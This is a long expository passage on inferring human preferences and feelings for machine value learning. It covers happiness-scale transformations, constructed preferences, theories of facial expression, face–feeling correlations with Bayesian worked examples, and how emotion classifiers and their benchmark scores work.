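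Researchers therefore usually assume that happiness follows a bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Bond and Lang show that this helps only if the groups have exactly the same variance. Otherwise, one can stretch the upper end of the scale without changing anyone's position in the order, so that average happiness becomes

exp(cμ + ½c²σ²)

where c sets the strength of the stretch. Because the variance now raises the average, a group with a lower mean and more variation can overtake. Take a group with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another with a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.4. At c = 1 both averages are exp(1.5), and with any stronger stretch the second group comes out ahead. At that point neither distribution is as lopsided as incomes in the United States, which Bond and Lang use for comparison.

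Stretching the lower end has the opposite effect. Under the usual assumption, Americans' average happiness fell slightly as income per head rose. A stretch of c = 0.68 is enough to turn this into a small rise, but the rise becomes statistically significant at the 10% level only when c reaches 1.87. These results still assume that people mean the same thing by "very happy". Answers to a three-point question can't show whether men are happier than women or just have lower standards for calling themselves happy.

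Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research?*, reply that people use these scales in a roughly linear way, so that many of the stretches that would reverse a result are implausible. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured how linear the use is. They asked 1,127 American and British adults to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then to place sliders on a line to show how far apart the numbers had felt. Their index of non-linearity is

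C = SD(gaps) / largest possible SD(gaps)

where SD is the standard deviation. It is 0 if all the steps are equal and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. After they excluded people who failed their checks and corrected for lazy use of the sliders, the average was 0.17. The sliders rely on yet another self-report, so Kaiser and Lepinteur also had people rate their own height on a scale and then give the actual figure. That method gave a similar result.

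They then reanalysed more than 40,000 published estimates from over 80 papers. About a quarter of the results could change sign with a plausible amount of non-linearity, and about 60% could if any order-preserving numbering were allowed. Precise estimates and those from natural experiments were less likely to change sign. The order of the two invented towns would change easily, at a C of only 0.11.

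Bond and Lang are right about what the answers alone can prove, but most published findings about the direction of an effect hold under reasonable assumptions. Findings about the size of an effect are less robust. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the amount of income that would make up for unemployment varied substantially even under plausible ways of numbering the answers. This is a serious limitation for a machine that has to weigh one good against another, because it needs to know how much of one to give up for the other, not just that both matter.

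Timing survey answers may help researchers interpret them. *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) confirmed in an online experiment that response times help indicate where people stand within an answer category. People tend to decide faster when their happiness is far from the boundary between two answers. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) extends the method to other hidden quantities, including how strongly people prefer one option to another.

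### Designing a news feed for somebody else

Some of these weaknesses matter less if people have time to think and a concrete task. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young American social media users one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. The users then divided ten coins among eight new posts of the same types, according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. Kim and colleagues counted a gap between stated and revealed preferences when someone engaged with a low-quality type of post but gave it one coin or none.

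Kim and colleagues screened out four of the 48 people who began the survey because they showed no gap. Others dropped out or were ineligible, which left a final sample of 20. Because of this screening, the study can't show how common the gap is, and its finding that users preferred high-quality sources when allocating coins but not when clicking partly follows from how they were selected. The threshold was also lenient, since an even split would give each post 1.25 coins.

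The interviews are more informative. Each participant chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and built an ideal feed for that person from 15 real Facebook posts. These feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement even less than random feeds did, and they put more trustworthy sources at the top. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy as a value and five mentioned entertainment. The feeds also mixed political views about as much as the engagement ranking did, whereas the simulated Twitter feed based on stated preferences had cut posts from the other side.

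Kim and colleagues used fictional users partly to reduce social desirability bias, because participants did not have to reveal their own tastes. But people may want more fact-checking for a stranger than for themselves, as Kim and colleagues partly acknowledge. The feeds are better evidence of what participants think a good feed is than of what they would enjoy reading regularly.

Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two had deliberately thought like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which outlets were reliable. A system that learned only from the feeds of these last two would have inferred that they valued controversy. If it had also recorded what they said they were trying to do, it could have inferred that they lacked information.

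### Preferences made by the question

One of Kim's participants said that users might feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic made the stronger claim that people often have no ready-made preference to report and form one when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind.

His best-known evidence comes from experiments he published with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average returns. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Many people chose the safe bet but, when asked to price each bet, put a higher price on the long shot. Of 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

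Slovic and Lichtenstein explained that people who name a price for a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, while people who choose between bets give more weight to the odds. Random error would not produce such a regular pattern. It is also unclear which answer a machine should correct, since the person gave both sincerely about the same two bets.

A system could still learn a good deal. People probably have settled views on familiar things such as their usual breakfast, and Slovic did not claim that they construct every preference from scratch. Even in the bets, everyone would rather win more and lose less, though there may be no exact rate at which a person trades a better chance of winning for a bigger prize. The effect of the question is also predictable, so a system could learn how people's answers change between pricing and choosing. In inverse reinforcement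 learning terms, it would be learning about the planner, and there might be no single reward function behind it.

The learner's questions could also change what it is trying to learn. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* cites studies in which people came to like an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people rejected a face they had wanted if they had reached it through the wrong movement, and that this mistake changed their later preferences. If an assistant keeps asking its user to choose, the answers may therefore become more consistent, partly because the assistant has helped to create the preference.

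In a 1993 paper on valuing the environment, Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic accepted this and proposed that analysts should work less like archaeologists uncovering existing values and more like architects helping to build sound ones. A machine that followed their advice would show the gambler both answers, explain why they conflict and let him decide again. Its designers would have to judge for themselves which ways of asking and explaining are fair, because the gambler's answer to that question would also depend on how they asked it.

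## Studies of faces and bodies as evidence of feeling

Asking people what they prefer can change their preferences. Faces are an attractive signal of liking because people wince and laugh without being asked, even while they are busy with something else. Rats and babies make different mouth movements for sweet and bitter tastes. But adults' faces are harder to interpret, because adults have more control over their expressions, are usually around other people, and feel many things besides pleasure and disgust at food.

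Psychologists have argued for more than fifty years about what an adult's expression reveals. A machine would draw different conclusions from the same smile depending on which of their three main accounts it used.

### Three accounts of facial expression

Basic emotion theory, which Paul Ekman developed, holds that a small set of emotions evolved, each with its own facial expression. The usual list is anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Ekman wrote in 1980 that people who feel an emotion and are not trying to disguise it make the same facial expression wherever they come from. He attributed exceptions to display rules, the social norms about when to show or hide a feeling.

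Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro defend a looser version in *Debate* (Cordaro, Fridlund and colleagues, 2015), an exchange between supporters of all three accounts. They recognise about twenty emotions and include voice, gaze, posture and touch among the ways of expressing them. They accept that expressions vary with the person and the situation, and that the predicted muscle movements correlate only weakly with reported feelings, at about .25 to .40. They still think people usually feel what they signal.

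Constructionists such as Lisa Feldman Barrett and James Russell think "anger" is a label for many different events. An angry person may scowl, cry or laugh, and someone who scowls may only be concentrating. On this account, no emotion has a standard expression, and how people express it varies with the situation. Russell suggests splitting each emotion into components and finding out which of them moves the face. The wide eyes of the "fear face", for example, might come from looking around for an escape route. In one experiment he cites, people watching a horror film had nothing to escape from, and they rarely made that face even though they said they were afraid.

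Alan Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli see facial expressions as moves in a social interaction. A smile can encourage someone to come closer, and a threatening face warns of a possible attack if the other person doesn't back down. In a 1991 experiment, Fridlund recorded the smile muscles of people watching a pleasant film. They smiled more when a friend was with them, or when they believed a friend was watching the same film elsewhere, but they did not report being happier. Fridlund thinks emotion adds nothing to the explanation of such displays.

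These accounts have moved closer together, and all sides now seem to reject a one-to-one match between emotions and expressions. Van Heijst and Kret (2025) argue that basic emotion theory and Barrett's theory can complement each other because they address different questions. *Lisa Feldman Barrett versus Paul Ekman on facial expressions & basic emotions*, an essay on the two researchers' books, concludes that both are right to reject the views they attribute to each other, but that they contradict each other much less than they think.

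The theories of Ekman, Barrett and Fridlund have different implications for a household robot that films its owner smiling at dinner. If Ekman is right, the robot can take the smile as a sign of pleasure unless the owner has a reason to pretend. If Barrett is right, the robot first has to learn how this owner's face moves in this kind of situation. If Fridlund is right, the smile is mainly evidence of what the owner wants from the other people at the table. An owner who learned that the robot responded to smiles might also start smiling to request things from it.

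### Reliability and specificity

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence on the six emotions in Ekman's list. They distinguish two properties an expression needs before anyone can infer a feeling from it. Reliability means people who have the feeling make the expression often enough. Specificity means people don't make it in other states, such as confusion or indigestion, more often than chance would predict. In terms of Bayes' rule, reliability concerns P(expression | feeling), and specificity requires P(expression | no feeling) to be low.

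Someone who scowls all day will scowl whenever he is angry, so his scowl is perfectly reliable evidence of anger by the first standard. It is worthless by the second because he also scowls when he isn't angry. Barrett and colleagues count reliability of 70–90% as strong evidence for the common view of expressions, 40–69% as moderate and 20–39% as weak. They add that a finding should hold across situations and cultures, and that researchers should have independent evidence that the person has the feeling.

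Describing a face is easier than working out what the person feels. Trained coders watch a video and record action units, each a visible movement of one facial muscle or muscle group. Action unit 12, for instance, is a raising of the lip corners, and action unit 4 is a lowering of the brows. The codes describe movement without assuming any emotion.

What the person feels is harder to establish. No known bodily measurement singles out one emotion. Blood pressure, for example, may rise, fall or stay the same in anger. Researchers therefore usually ask people how they felt, or assume, for example, that a sad film made them sad. This means they are measuring how well faces agree with another imperfect signal, and either could be the cause of poor agreement. Keltner and Cordaro point out that people's reports become more biased as time passes after the event, which would make faces look less informative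 than they are.

### The dispute over co-occurrence

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) reports three analyses that combine the results of earlier studies to find out how often feelings and their predicted expressions occur together.

| What the studies measured | Average result |
|---|---|
| How often the full predicted expression accompanied the emotion | .13 |
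| The same, counting partial expressions as well | .23 |
| Correlation between the intensity of the feeling and of the expression | .30 |

Agreement was highest for disgust and lowest for surprise. Full surprise requires raised brows, raised upper eyelids and a dropped jaw, so raised eyebrows alone are a partial expression. By Barrett and colleagues' thresholds, the first figure is too low to count even as weak evidence, and the second barely does. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

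Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers in a comment on this work, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*. They pointed out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. They also objected that the main analyses did not count amusement as happiness and left out studies that compared the same person at different times. They argued that including these studies would have made the effects larger still. Durán and Fernández-Dols replied, and the two sides still disagree about what "reliably" should mean.

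The objection about excluded studies matters for a personal assistant, which would compare its owner's face at one meal with the same face at another. Differences between expressive and reserved people would not affect that comparison. Studies that compare one person's expressions on different occasions may therefore be a better guide to how well the assistant would work than studies that compare different people.

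The rest of the dispute is partly about what the effect is for. A correlation of .30 means that one measure accounts for 9% of the variation in the other. If both follow bell curves, someone whose expression is stronger than average has a probability of

1/2 + arcsin(0.30)/π ≈ 0.60

of also having a stronger feeling than average. Guessing would be right half the time. For a psychologist who wants to know whether feelings and faces have anything to do with each other, this settles the matter. A judge who reads remorse in a defendant's face would be wrong far too often. A film studio that compares the reactions of two large audiences could still find the same correlation useful, because errors about individual viewers would tend to cancel out, unless they all ran in the same direction.

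Witkower, Rule and Tracy compare the effect with typical findings in psychology, few of which anyone would use to diagnose an individual. Barrett and colleagues ask whether an expression is good enough for such a diagnosis, so both assessments can be right.

### Reactions to 2,185 videos

The largest study of faces and reported feelings shows how much averaging helps. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos, including births, funerals, accidents and practical jokes. Most viewers were in North America, Europe or Japan. After each video, they chose from 34 emotion words and rated the intensity of each chosen feeling on a scale of 1 to 100.

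A neural network described the viewers' faces, as did human raters who did not know what the viewers had been watching. Cowen and colleagues then used these descriptions to predict the feelings the viewers reported. The reports contained 21 distinguishable kinds of experience, and expressions predicted at least 12 of them.

| Prediction of the average viewer's feelings | Correlation in the US | Correlation in Japan |
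|---|---|---|
| From one viewer's face | .26 | .14 |
| From the average face of many viewers | .70 | .80 |
| From average faces, with a model trained in the other country | .54 | .01 |
| The same, after adjusting for how strongly people in each country move their faces | .61 | .67 |

One viewer's face is a poor guide to what the average viewer felt, because people differ in what they find funny or upsetting. A single American recording captured 14.5% of the relevant variation in average American expressions, and a single Japanese recording captured 3.1%. If one recording captures a share R, the average of N recordings captures

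N × R / (N × R + 1 − R)

Ten American recordings therefore capture about 63%, and ten Japanese recordings about 24%. Averaging over people helps show how a film affects audiences, but an assistant with a single owner can't use other people's averages to find out what that owner feels.

Cowen and colleagues also compared people's facial expressions with their own reports of what they felt. About 70% of the variation in reported feeling that expressions could explain was specific to the individual. The rest was shared with other viewers, in the same country or the other one. So expressions carry some information about personal taste. But the 70% is a share of only the variation that expressions explained. Cowen and colleagues could not determine how much expressions left unexplained, because they did not know how consistently people used the 34 words.

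A model trained on American faces was useless for interpreting the expressions of Japanese viewers until Cowen and colleagues adjusted for intensity by subtracting each country's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were over 60% more pronounced in North America and Europe than in Japan, but their meaning was largely the same. An assistant may need a similar adjustment for a reserved owner, whose slight smile could mean as much as another person's grin.

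The study gives stronger evidence for a link between feeling and expression than for how people behave unprompted. Some people in a pilot study had suppressed their reactions, so the researchers told viewers to use their faces expressively to help others understand their feelings. Fridlund could reasonably reply that this led viewers to treat the webcam as an audience. Only 61 people took the Japanese survey, compared with 1,332 for the English one. Several of the researchers, including Alan Cowen, work at Hume AI, a company that sells software for measuring emotional expression.

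The analysis also could not separate joy from relief, or sadness from anger. The study therefore gives no reason to expect a face to show whether the person with the bowl of crisps is enjoying a treat or only getting rid of a craving, though relief at satisfying a craving may look different from relief at the end of a tense video.

### Evidence from more cultures

An earlier study by Cowen and colleagues, whose abstract Bownds (2020) reprinted on his blog, covered far more countries. A neural network looked for 16 kinds of expression in 6 million online videos from 144 countries and compared them with what was going on, such as a wedding or a sporting competition. The expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world. Nobody had asked the people in the videos how they felt, so the study links expressions to occasions but doesn't show whether wedding guests, for example, smile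 because they are happy or because people are expected to smile at weddings.

People who post videos online also share much of their culture. A harder test would be to film people in small, remote societies in daily life, but Barrett and colleagues found no study that had systematically measured their spontaneous facial movements during emotional events. The best-known evidence from such societies comes mostly from asking people to pose expressions or label them. In one study, Ekman asked Fore people in Papua New Guinea to show how their faces would look if they were the person in a short story. American students then chose the emotion from six words. They picked the intended one for 73% of happy poses and 68% of sad ones, but only 27% of surprised and 18% of frightened ones.

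Other experiments suggest that at least one of the standard expressions means something else in some places. Crivelli and colleagues found that Trobriand Islanders, also in Papua New Guinea, interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping "fear face" as a threat. A machine programmed with Ekman's list would treat a Trobriander making this face as someone who needed reassurance, when he might want the machine to back off.

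Such errors do less harm if a value learner only needs valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. In one case, babies lowered their brows and pressed their lips together after someone took away a biscuit. The psychologist Joseph Campos and his team first interpreted these movements as anger, but later concluded that they indicated distress in general. A machine could use that broader interpretation to decide whether to give the biscuit back.

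### Duchenne smiles and posed expressions

People also smile out of politeness, so researchers have looked for a detail that distinguishes smiles of pleasure from polite ones. The best-known candidate is the Duchenne smile, which raises the corners of the mouth and also uses the muscle around the eyes, lifting the cheeks and wrinkling the skin at the outer corners of the eyes. In 2021 Kennon Sheldon and colleagues argued that this smile reliably signals that someone feels good, how good they feel, and whether they are generally in a good mood.

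*More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* is a critical reply that re-examines the studies Sheldon's team cited and describes most of the findings as inconclusive, irrelevant, incomplete or misread. According to the reply, people often make Duchenne smiles deliberately and without feeling good, and no single study fully supports the idea that these smiles indicate only pleasure. That is a demanding standard, since Duchenne smiles could be useful evidence of pleasure even if they sometimes occur without it.

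Crivelli and colleagues filmed judo fighters who had just won their matches, when feelings are strong and there is little time to pretend. In the first study, as summarised by Barrett and colleagues, only 8 of 55 winners made a Duchenne smile, all of them while interacting with somebody. In the second, 25 of 119 did. Whether a winner was interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than how happy he later said he had been. But almost all the winners were presumably happy, so there was little variation in happiness to compare with their smiles. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that happy people often don't smile than that smiles are unrelated to happiness.

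Photographs of actors and volunteers make the link look much tighter. In *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025), the researchers blame this on a confusion between three questions:

- What do people's faces do when they have a feeling?
- How accurately can observers tell what someone feels?
- What do observers think a face expresses, whatever the person feels?

Posed photographs can address only the last question, because there is no matching feeling to compare the pose with. Yet researchers have often presented agreement about such photographs as skill in recognising emotions. Dawel and colleagues surveyed studies of face perception published from 2000 to 2020 and found that two-thirds used faces from just four sources. Their own data suggest that many of these faces don't even look genuinely emotional to observers.

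Deliberate and spontaneous expressions also depend partly on different nerve pathways. Dawel and colleagues cite patients with brain damage who can smile when a doctor asks them to but not when something pleases them, and others with the reverse problem. In most people, the two systems work together, so few smiles come from feeling or will alone.

Even poses become more varied when the person posing has a detailed story to work with. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, analysed 604 photographs of professional actors. One scenario was about a biker who walks out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. Other people rated which of 13 emotions each scenario evoked, and coders recorded the actors' action units. The researchers scored the match between a pose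 and the predicted expression as

m = 2 × (shared action units) / (total action units in both)

If the predicted smile consists of units 6 and 12 and the actor uses 6, 7 and 12, m is twice the number of shared units divided by the total in both sets, or 4/5 = 0.8. Only the predicted expressions for fear, happiness and surprise were even moderately reliable and specific. One group of similar smiles came from scenarios of happiness, interest, pride and surprise. Actors in a photograph are trying to communicate with a viewer and may feel nothing, so this is evidence about how people portray emotions. It weakens the idea that people naturally use a standard set of faces when they want others to understand them.

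Agreement among observers is also a weak test because it may not predict behavior. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* points out that there is little evidence that faces most people label as angry predict what the people making them do next. A value learner would need to check whether its readings of faces predict behavior.

### Posture and other signs from the body

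In 2012 Hillel Aviezer, Yaacov Trope and Alexander Todorov found that strong feelings are hard to read from the face alone. They used photographs of tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. Some observers saw only the face, some only the body, and some the whole player, and all rated how positive or negative the player's feeling was. Only those who saw the body, with or without the face, could tell winners from losers.

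The researchers then pasted winners' faces onto losers' bodies and the other way round. The ratings followed the body, although people tended to believe they were judging by the face. The results were similar for photographs of other extreme moments of pleasure, pain, victory and grief.

This casts some doubt on the idea that faces at least reveal valence, meaning whether a feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. But each photograph captured only one instant at the height of a reaction, and a video might have made the difference obvious a second later. Still, a machine that crops a picture to its owner's face may discard the most useful part, the body.

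Posture can also help distinguish feelings that people express with a smile. According to Keltner and Cordaro, people expressing pride smile with the head back and the chest expanded. Embarrassed people hold back the smile, lower the head and look away. People expressing love smile with long eye contact, a tilted head and open hands. Keltner and Cordaro also report that people can convey gratitude by touch but not by face or voice alone.

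Jessica Tracy and David Matsumoto found in 2008 that judo athletes at the Olympic and Paralympic Games, including some blind from birth, raised their arms and expanded their chests after winning. The athletes blind from birth can't have learned this posture by watching others, which suggests that it evolved. But they all won in front of a crowd, and Fridlund could describe the posture as an evolved way of claiming status.

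Pain has a more settled set of signs. Kenneth Prkachin and Patricia Solomon proposed a score in 2008 that adds up four facial movements:

pain = brow lowering + (cheek raising or eyelid tightening) + (nose wrinkling or upper-lip raising) + eye closure

Where the formula lists alternative movements, the coder scores the stronger one. Each of the first three terms runs from 0 to 5, and eye closure counts as 0 or 1, so the maximum score is 16. Several of these movements also occur in other states. For example, nose wrinkling and a raised upper lip are part of the standard expression of disgust.

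People in pain also limp, groan, and guard or rub the part that hurts. A 2003 meta-analysis by Jennifer Labus and colleagues found an average correlation of only about .26 between such behaviour and the intensity of pain people reported. People can suffer quietly or exaggerate their pain. When Marian Bartlett and colleagues showed observers videos of real and faked pain in 2014, the observers did no better than chance at telling them apart, and training raised their accuracy to only 55%.

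Doctors and nurses rely on these signs anyway when a patient can't speak. One scale for advanced dementia gives 0 to 2 points each for breathing, groaning or crying, facial expression, body language and how hard the patient is to console. A high total is a good reason to look for a cause and try a painkiller. A total of zero is much weaker evidence of comfort, and the patient can't confirm it.

### What one expression is worth

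Bayes' rule turns these findings into an estimate for a single case. Suppose an assistant serves its owner a new dish and starts with a 50% probability that the owner enjoys it. Durán and Fernández-Dols give 23% as the average rate at which an emotion comes with at least part of its predicted expression. Assume that the owner makes the same expression 10% of the time without enjoying the food. If the assistant sees the expression, the probability of enjoyment becomes

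(0.5 × 0.23) / (0.5 × 0.23 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 70%

If it doesn't, the probability falls to

(0.5 × 0.77) / (0.5 × 0.77 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 46%

The assistant can therefore learn something from a smile but almost nothing from a blank face, which it will see most of the time because smiles appear in only 16.5% of all cases. If it guessed "enjoys it" after every smile and "doesn't enjoy it" after every blank face, it would be right 56.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

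The 10% is an assumption because most studies do not report how often the expression appears without the emotion. Barrett and colleagues could not assess specificity overall for that reason. Yet the answer depends heavily on it:

| Expression shown without enjoyment | Probability of enjoyment if seen | If not seen |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 44% |
| 10% | 70% | 46% |
| 20% | 53% | 49% |
| 30% | 43% | 52% |

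In the last row, the owner smiles more often at food they don't enjoy than at food they do, perhaps to avoid offending the cook, so a smile is evidence against enjoyment.

Repeated observations can help. With the original figures, each smile multiplies the odds by 2.3, so smiles at three separate meals would raise the probability from 50% to 92%, assuming the smiles are independent evidence. If the owner smiles at every meal out of habit, the second and third smiles add little to the first.

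Company may matter as much as habit. Suppose the owner smiles at 40% of the dishes they enjoy and 30% of the others when eating with a friend, but at only 10% and 1% when eating alone. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Fridlund's account suggests. A smile in company would then raise the probability of enjoyment from 50% to 57%, while a smile alone would raise it to 91%. The assistant would see fewer smiles when its owner ate alone, but each would be much better evidence of enjoyment, provided the owner was not smiling at the assistant.

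## How emotion classifiers work and what their test scores measure

The estimate of how strongly one smile indicates enjoyment assumed that the assistant detects every smile and never reports one that isn't there. Suppose its software detects 80% of the owner's smiles and reports a smile 10% of the time when there is none. If the owner smiles at 23% of the dishes they enjoy and 10% of the others, the software will report a smile at 26.1% of the enjoyed dishes and 17% of the rest. A reported smile then raises the probability of enjoyment from 50% to 61%, compared with 70% with perfect detection.

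To correct for errors like these, a designer needs to know how often the software is right. Most published accuracy figures instead measure how often the software's label matches one that somebody else gave the picture.

### From a camera image to a label

*OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit that follows the usual steps. A detector finds the face, and the software crops and straightens it. A neural network then locates up to 98 landmarks, which are points on features such as the eyes and lips, by computing a map of where each one probably lies. Another network summarises the face's overall appearance as a list of numbers. The toolkit joins this list to the landmark positions and passes the result to three modules, which estimate the active action units, the direction of each eye's gaze and the emotion. Many programs also use landmarks to estimate head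 pose, which helps them tell a lowered head from lowered brows.

In this toolkit, the emotion label doesn't depend on the action units. Other systems use an explicit rule, such as calling a face happy when the cheeks and lip corners are raised. People can read and dispute such a rule, but they have to judge a learned module by its results.

The emotion module scores a face on eight labels: neutral, happy, sad, surprised, afraid, angry, disgusted and contemptuous. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, using the same softmax rule that many IRL systems use for choices. Boredom and politeness are not among the labels, so the module can only represent a bored or polite face as a mixture of these eight.

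Training pushes the probabilities towards the label in the dataset. Hu and colleagues soften that target. With 10% softening, a face labelled happy gets a target of 91.25% happy and 1.25% for each other label. The target is the same whether every observer or only a bare majority called the face happy, so the network never learns how much the observers disagreed.

Some classifiers instead output valence and arousal (how calm or excited someone is). This suits a value learner better than emotion names, because it mostly needs valence. But Khan and Stinson (2025) note in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* that developers use such scales much less, because large collections of pictures are difficult to label this way.

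A developer can also measure only the facial movements and let a language model interpret them. *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (Feng, Fleig and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI tutors. The software took the strongest value of each action unit in a video and translated it into words. For example, a value of 1.7 for the lip corners became "moderately smiles". The tutor received these words along with the conversation. Human raters judged its replies more responsive to the student's face than those of a tutor that had only the text.

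A language model played each student in this experiment and chose from videos of people who had imitated expressions on request. No student was actually confused or bored, so the raters could judge only whether a reply suited the face in the video.

### Models that read the whole scene

A large multimodal model takes video frames and a written instruction and describes the person in sentences. It needs no separate landmark or action-unit stage, and it can use the surroundings. Someone frowning over a half-built bird feeder is probably concentrating, but a classifier given only the cropped face lacks that context.

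Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026), in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, tested this with 36 clips of people exchanging objects with a robot while they built and painted a bird feeder. Sixty online observers described the emotions they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, described the same clips, as did an older system that combined a face classifier's label with a list of objects. Software then scored how close each system's output was in meaning to the observers' descriptions. Gemini averaged 0.860 and the older system 0.771. The older system's entire answer for one clip was "neutral person", so the scale evidently gives high scores to answers that contain very little.

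When Hong and colleagues made Gemini answer in the older system's format and compared only the emotion words, its lead shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.009 (0.808 against 0.799). Gemini was reliably better at picking out the relevant objects, which is useful context but isn't evidence that it read the faces better.

On a scale from −1 to 1, the older system's descriptions were 0.43 more negative than the observers', while Gemini's were 0.58 more positive. Hong and colleagues count Gemini's result as better aligned because the observers mostly saw neutral or positive states. For a household assistant, though, overestimating contentment may be the worse error, because the assistant would keep serving a dish that its owner dislikes but is too polite to refuse.

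Feng and colleagues left full videos out of their comparison because processing them would be too slow and expensive for live tutoring. Video also doesn't always improve the reading. In *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025), models scored the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was markedly less reliable with the videos than with the transcripts.

Classifiers for other signals work in much the same way. Body-pose software locates joints such as shoulders and elbows and tracks how they move. Voice classifiers use the sound of speech, and text classifiers use the words. Voice tends to reveal more about arousal and words more about valence, so a system that has both can use each where it is more informative.

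### Labels from actors and observers

Developers need thousands of labelled examples but can rarely find out what the people in them felt. So they either tell people which expression to make or ask observers which emotion an expression seems to show.

*Facial Expression Recognition for Domestic Service Robots* (Giorgana and Ploeger, 2012), which Kavanagh, Linebarger and Schoots cited in their post *acknowledging human preference types to support value*, took the first approach. Giorgana and Ploeger trained software to sort photographs from a standard collection of posed expressions into joy, surprise, sadness and neutral. The software got about 88% right.

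The classifier correctly labelled every neutral face but mistook 19% of the joyful faces and 27% of the sad ones for neutral. The misclassified faces that Giorgana and Ploeger show all have faint expressions, which are presumably what a robot would mostly see at home. The test used photographs and no robot, and the people photographed did not have to feel the emotions they showed. The result was reasonable for image recognition in 2012, but the test did not measure whether a machine could detect liking.

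How convincing a posed photograph looks also depends on the emotion. Dawel and colleagues collected ratings for four standard sets of pictures. On average, 72% of the disgusted faces and 68% of the angry ones looked fake, compared with 7% of the happy ones. If a classifier trained on such pictures classifies happy faces better than angry ones, the acting may be part of the reason.

Labels from observers avoid the acting, but observers disagree. For *Chehre* (2026), 1,242 participants at a North American university watched videos of expressions prompted by emoji and chose the label that fitted best. Their agreement was 0.305 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most were about 20 years old, so a more varied group might well agree less. When a dataset reduces such judgements to a single label per video, a classifier can lose marks for an answer that many observers gave.

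Suppose there are only two labels, "pleased" and "not pleased". Let a be the share of cases in which the classifier agrees with the observers, and q the share in which the observers are right about the feeling. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the classifier is right about the feeling in a share of cases equal to

a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

With a at 90% and q at 60%, that is 58%. A score of 100% against the observers would raise it only to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show how benchmark scores can improve steadily with hardly any progress on the question that matters for learning values.

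Agreement with observers is the right target for some purposes. For example, a film director may want to know how an actor's face will look to an audience. Küster, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Using Automatic Human Affect Analysis in Consumer Research*, argue that a company predicting which product people will buy doesn't need to know whether a frown means displeasure or concentration, as long as the prediction is correct. Kleinberg et al. would call this a prediction problem, and the company can check its answers against sales. An assistant trying to find out whether its owner enjoyed dinner has what they call an inversion problem, because it has to infer what the owner felt.

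### Scores on current benchmarks

*Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines 11,072 photographs from four well-known datasets into a test called FERBench and uses it to test 20 general-purpose models. Random guessing would score between 12.5% and 14.3%.

| Model | RAF-DB | FERPlus | AffectNet | SFEW 2.0 | All four |
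|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.0% | 68.3% | 48.3% | 47.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.8% | 58.0% | 50.5% | 43.9% | 57.2% |
| InternVL3-8B (small, open weights) | 74.1% | 66.7% | 46.2% | 47.8% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 35.1% | 13.3% | 18.3% | 23.2% |

GPT-5 did badly mainly because it tended to answer "neutral" when a picture was blurry. In a household, this might be better than guessing, but it earns no credit on the benchmark. Most models recognised happy faces well but failed almost completely on contempt.

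Small models trained on a particular dataset do better on it than these general ones. Khan and Stinson list one with 89% accuracy on RAF-DB and another with 66% on AffectNet. Such models may be better at reading faces, but they could also have learned the habits of that dataset's labellers, and the score doesn't show how much each contributes.

Emotions are harder to recognize in videos. *From Perception to Cognition* (2025), a survey of multimodal models, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as the leader on the video benchmark MME-Emotion, with a recognition score of only 39.3. *E$^3$mo-Bench* (2026) separates the emotions that people in a video express from those the video evokes in viewers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 53.3% on expressed emotions and 61.5% on evoked ones. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores will probably rise, but a better model can't remove the difference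 between what observers see and what people feel.

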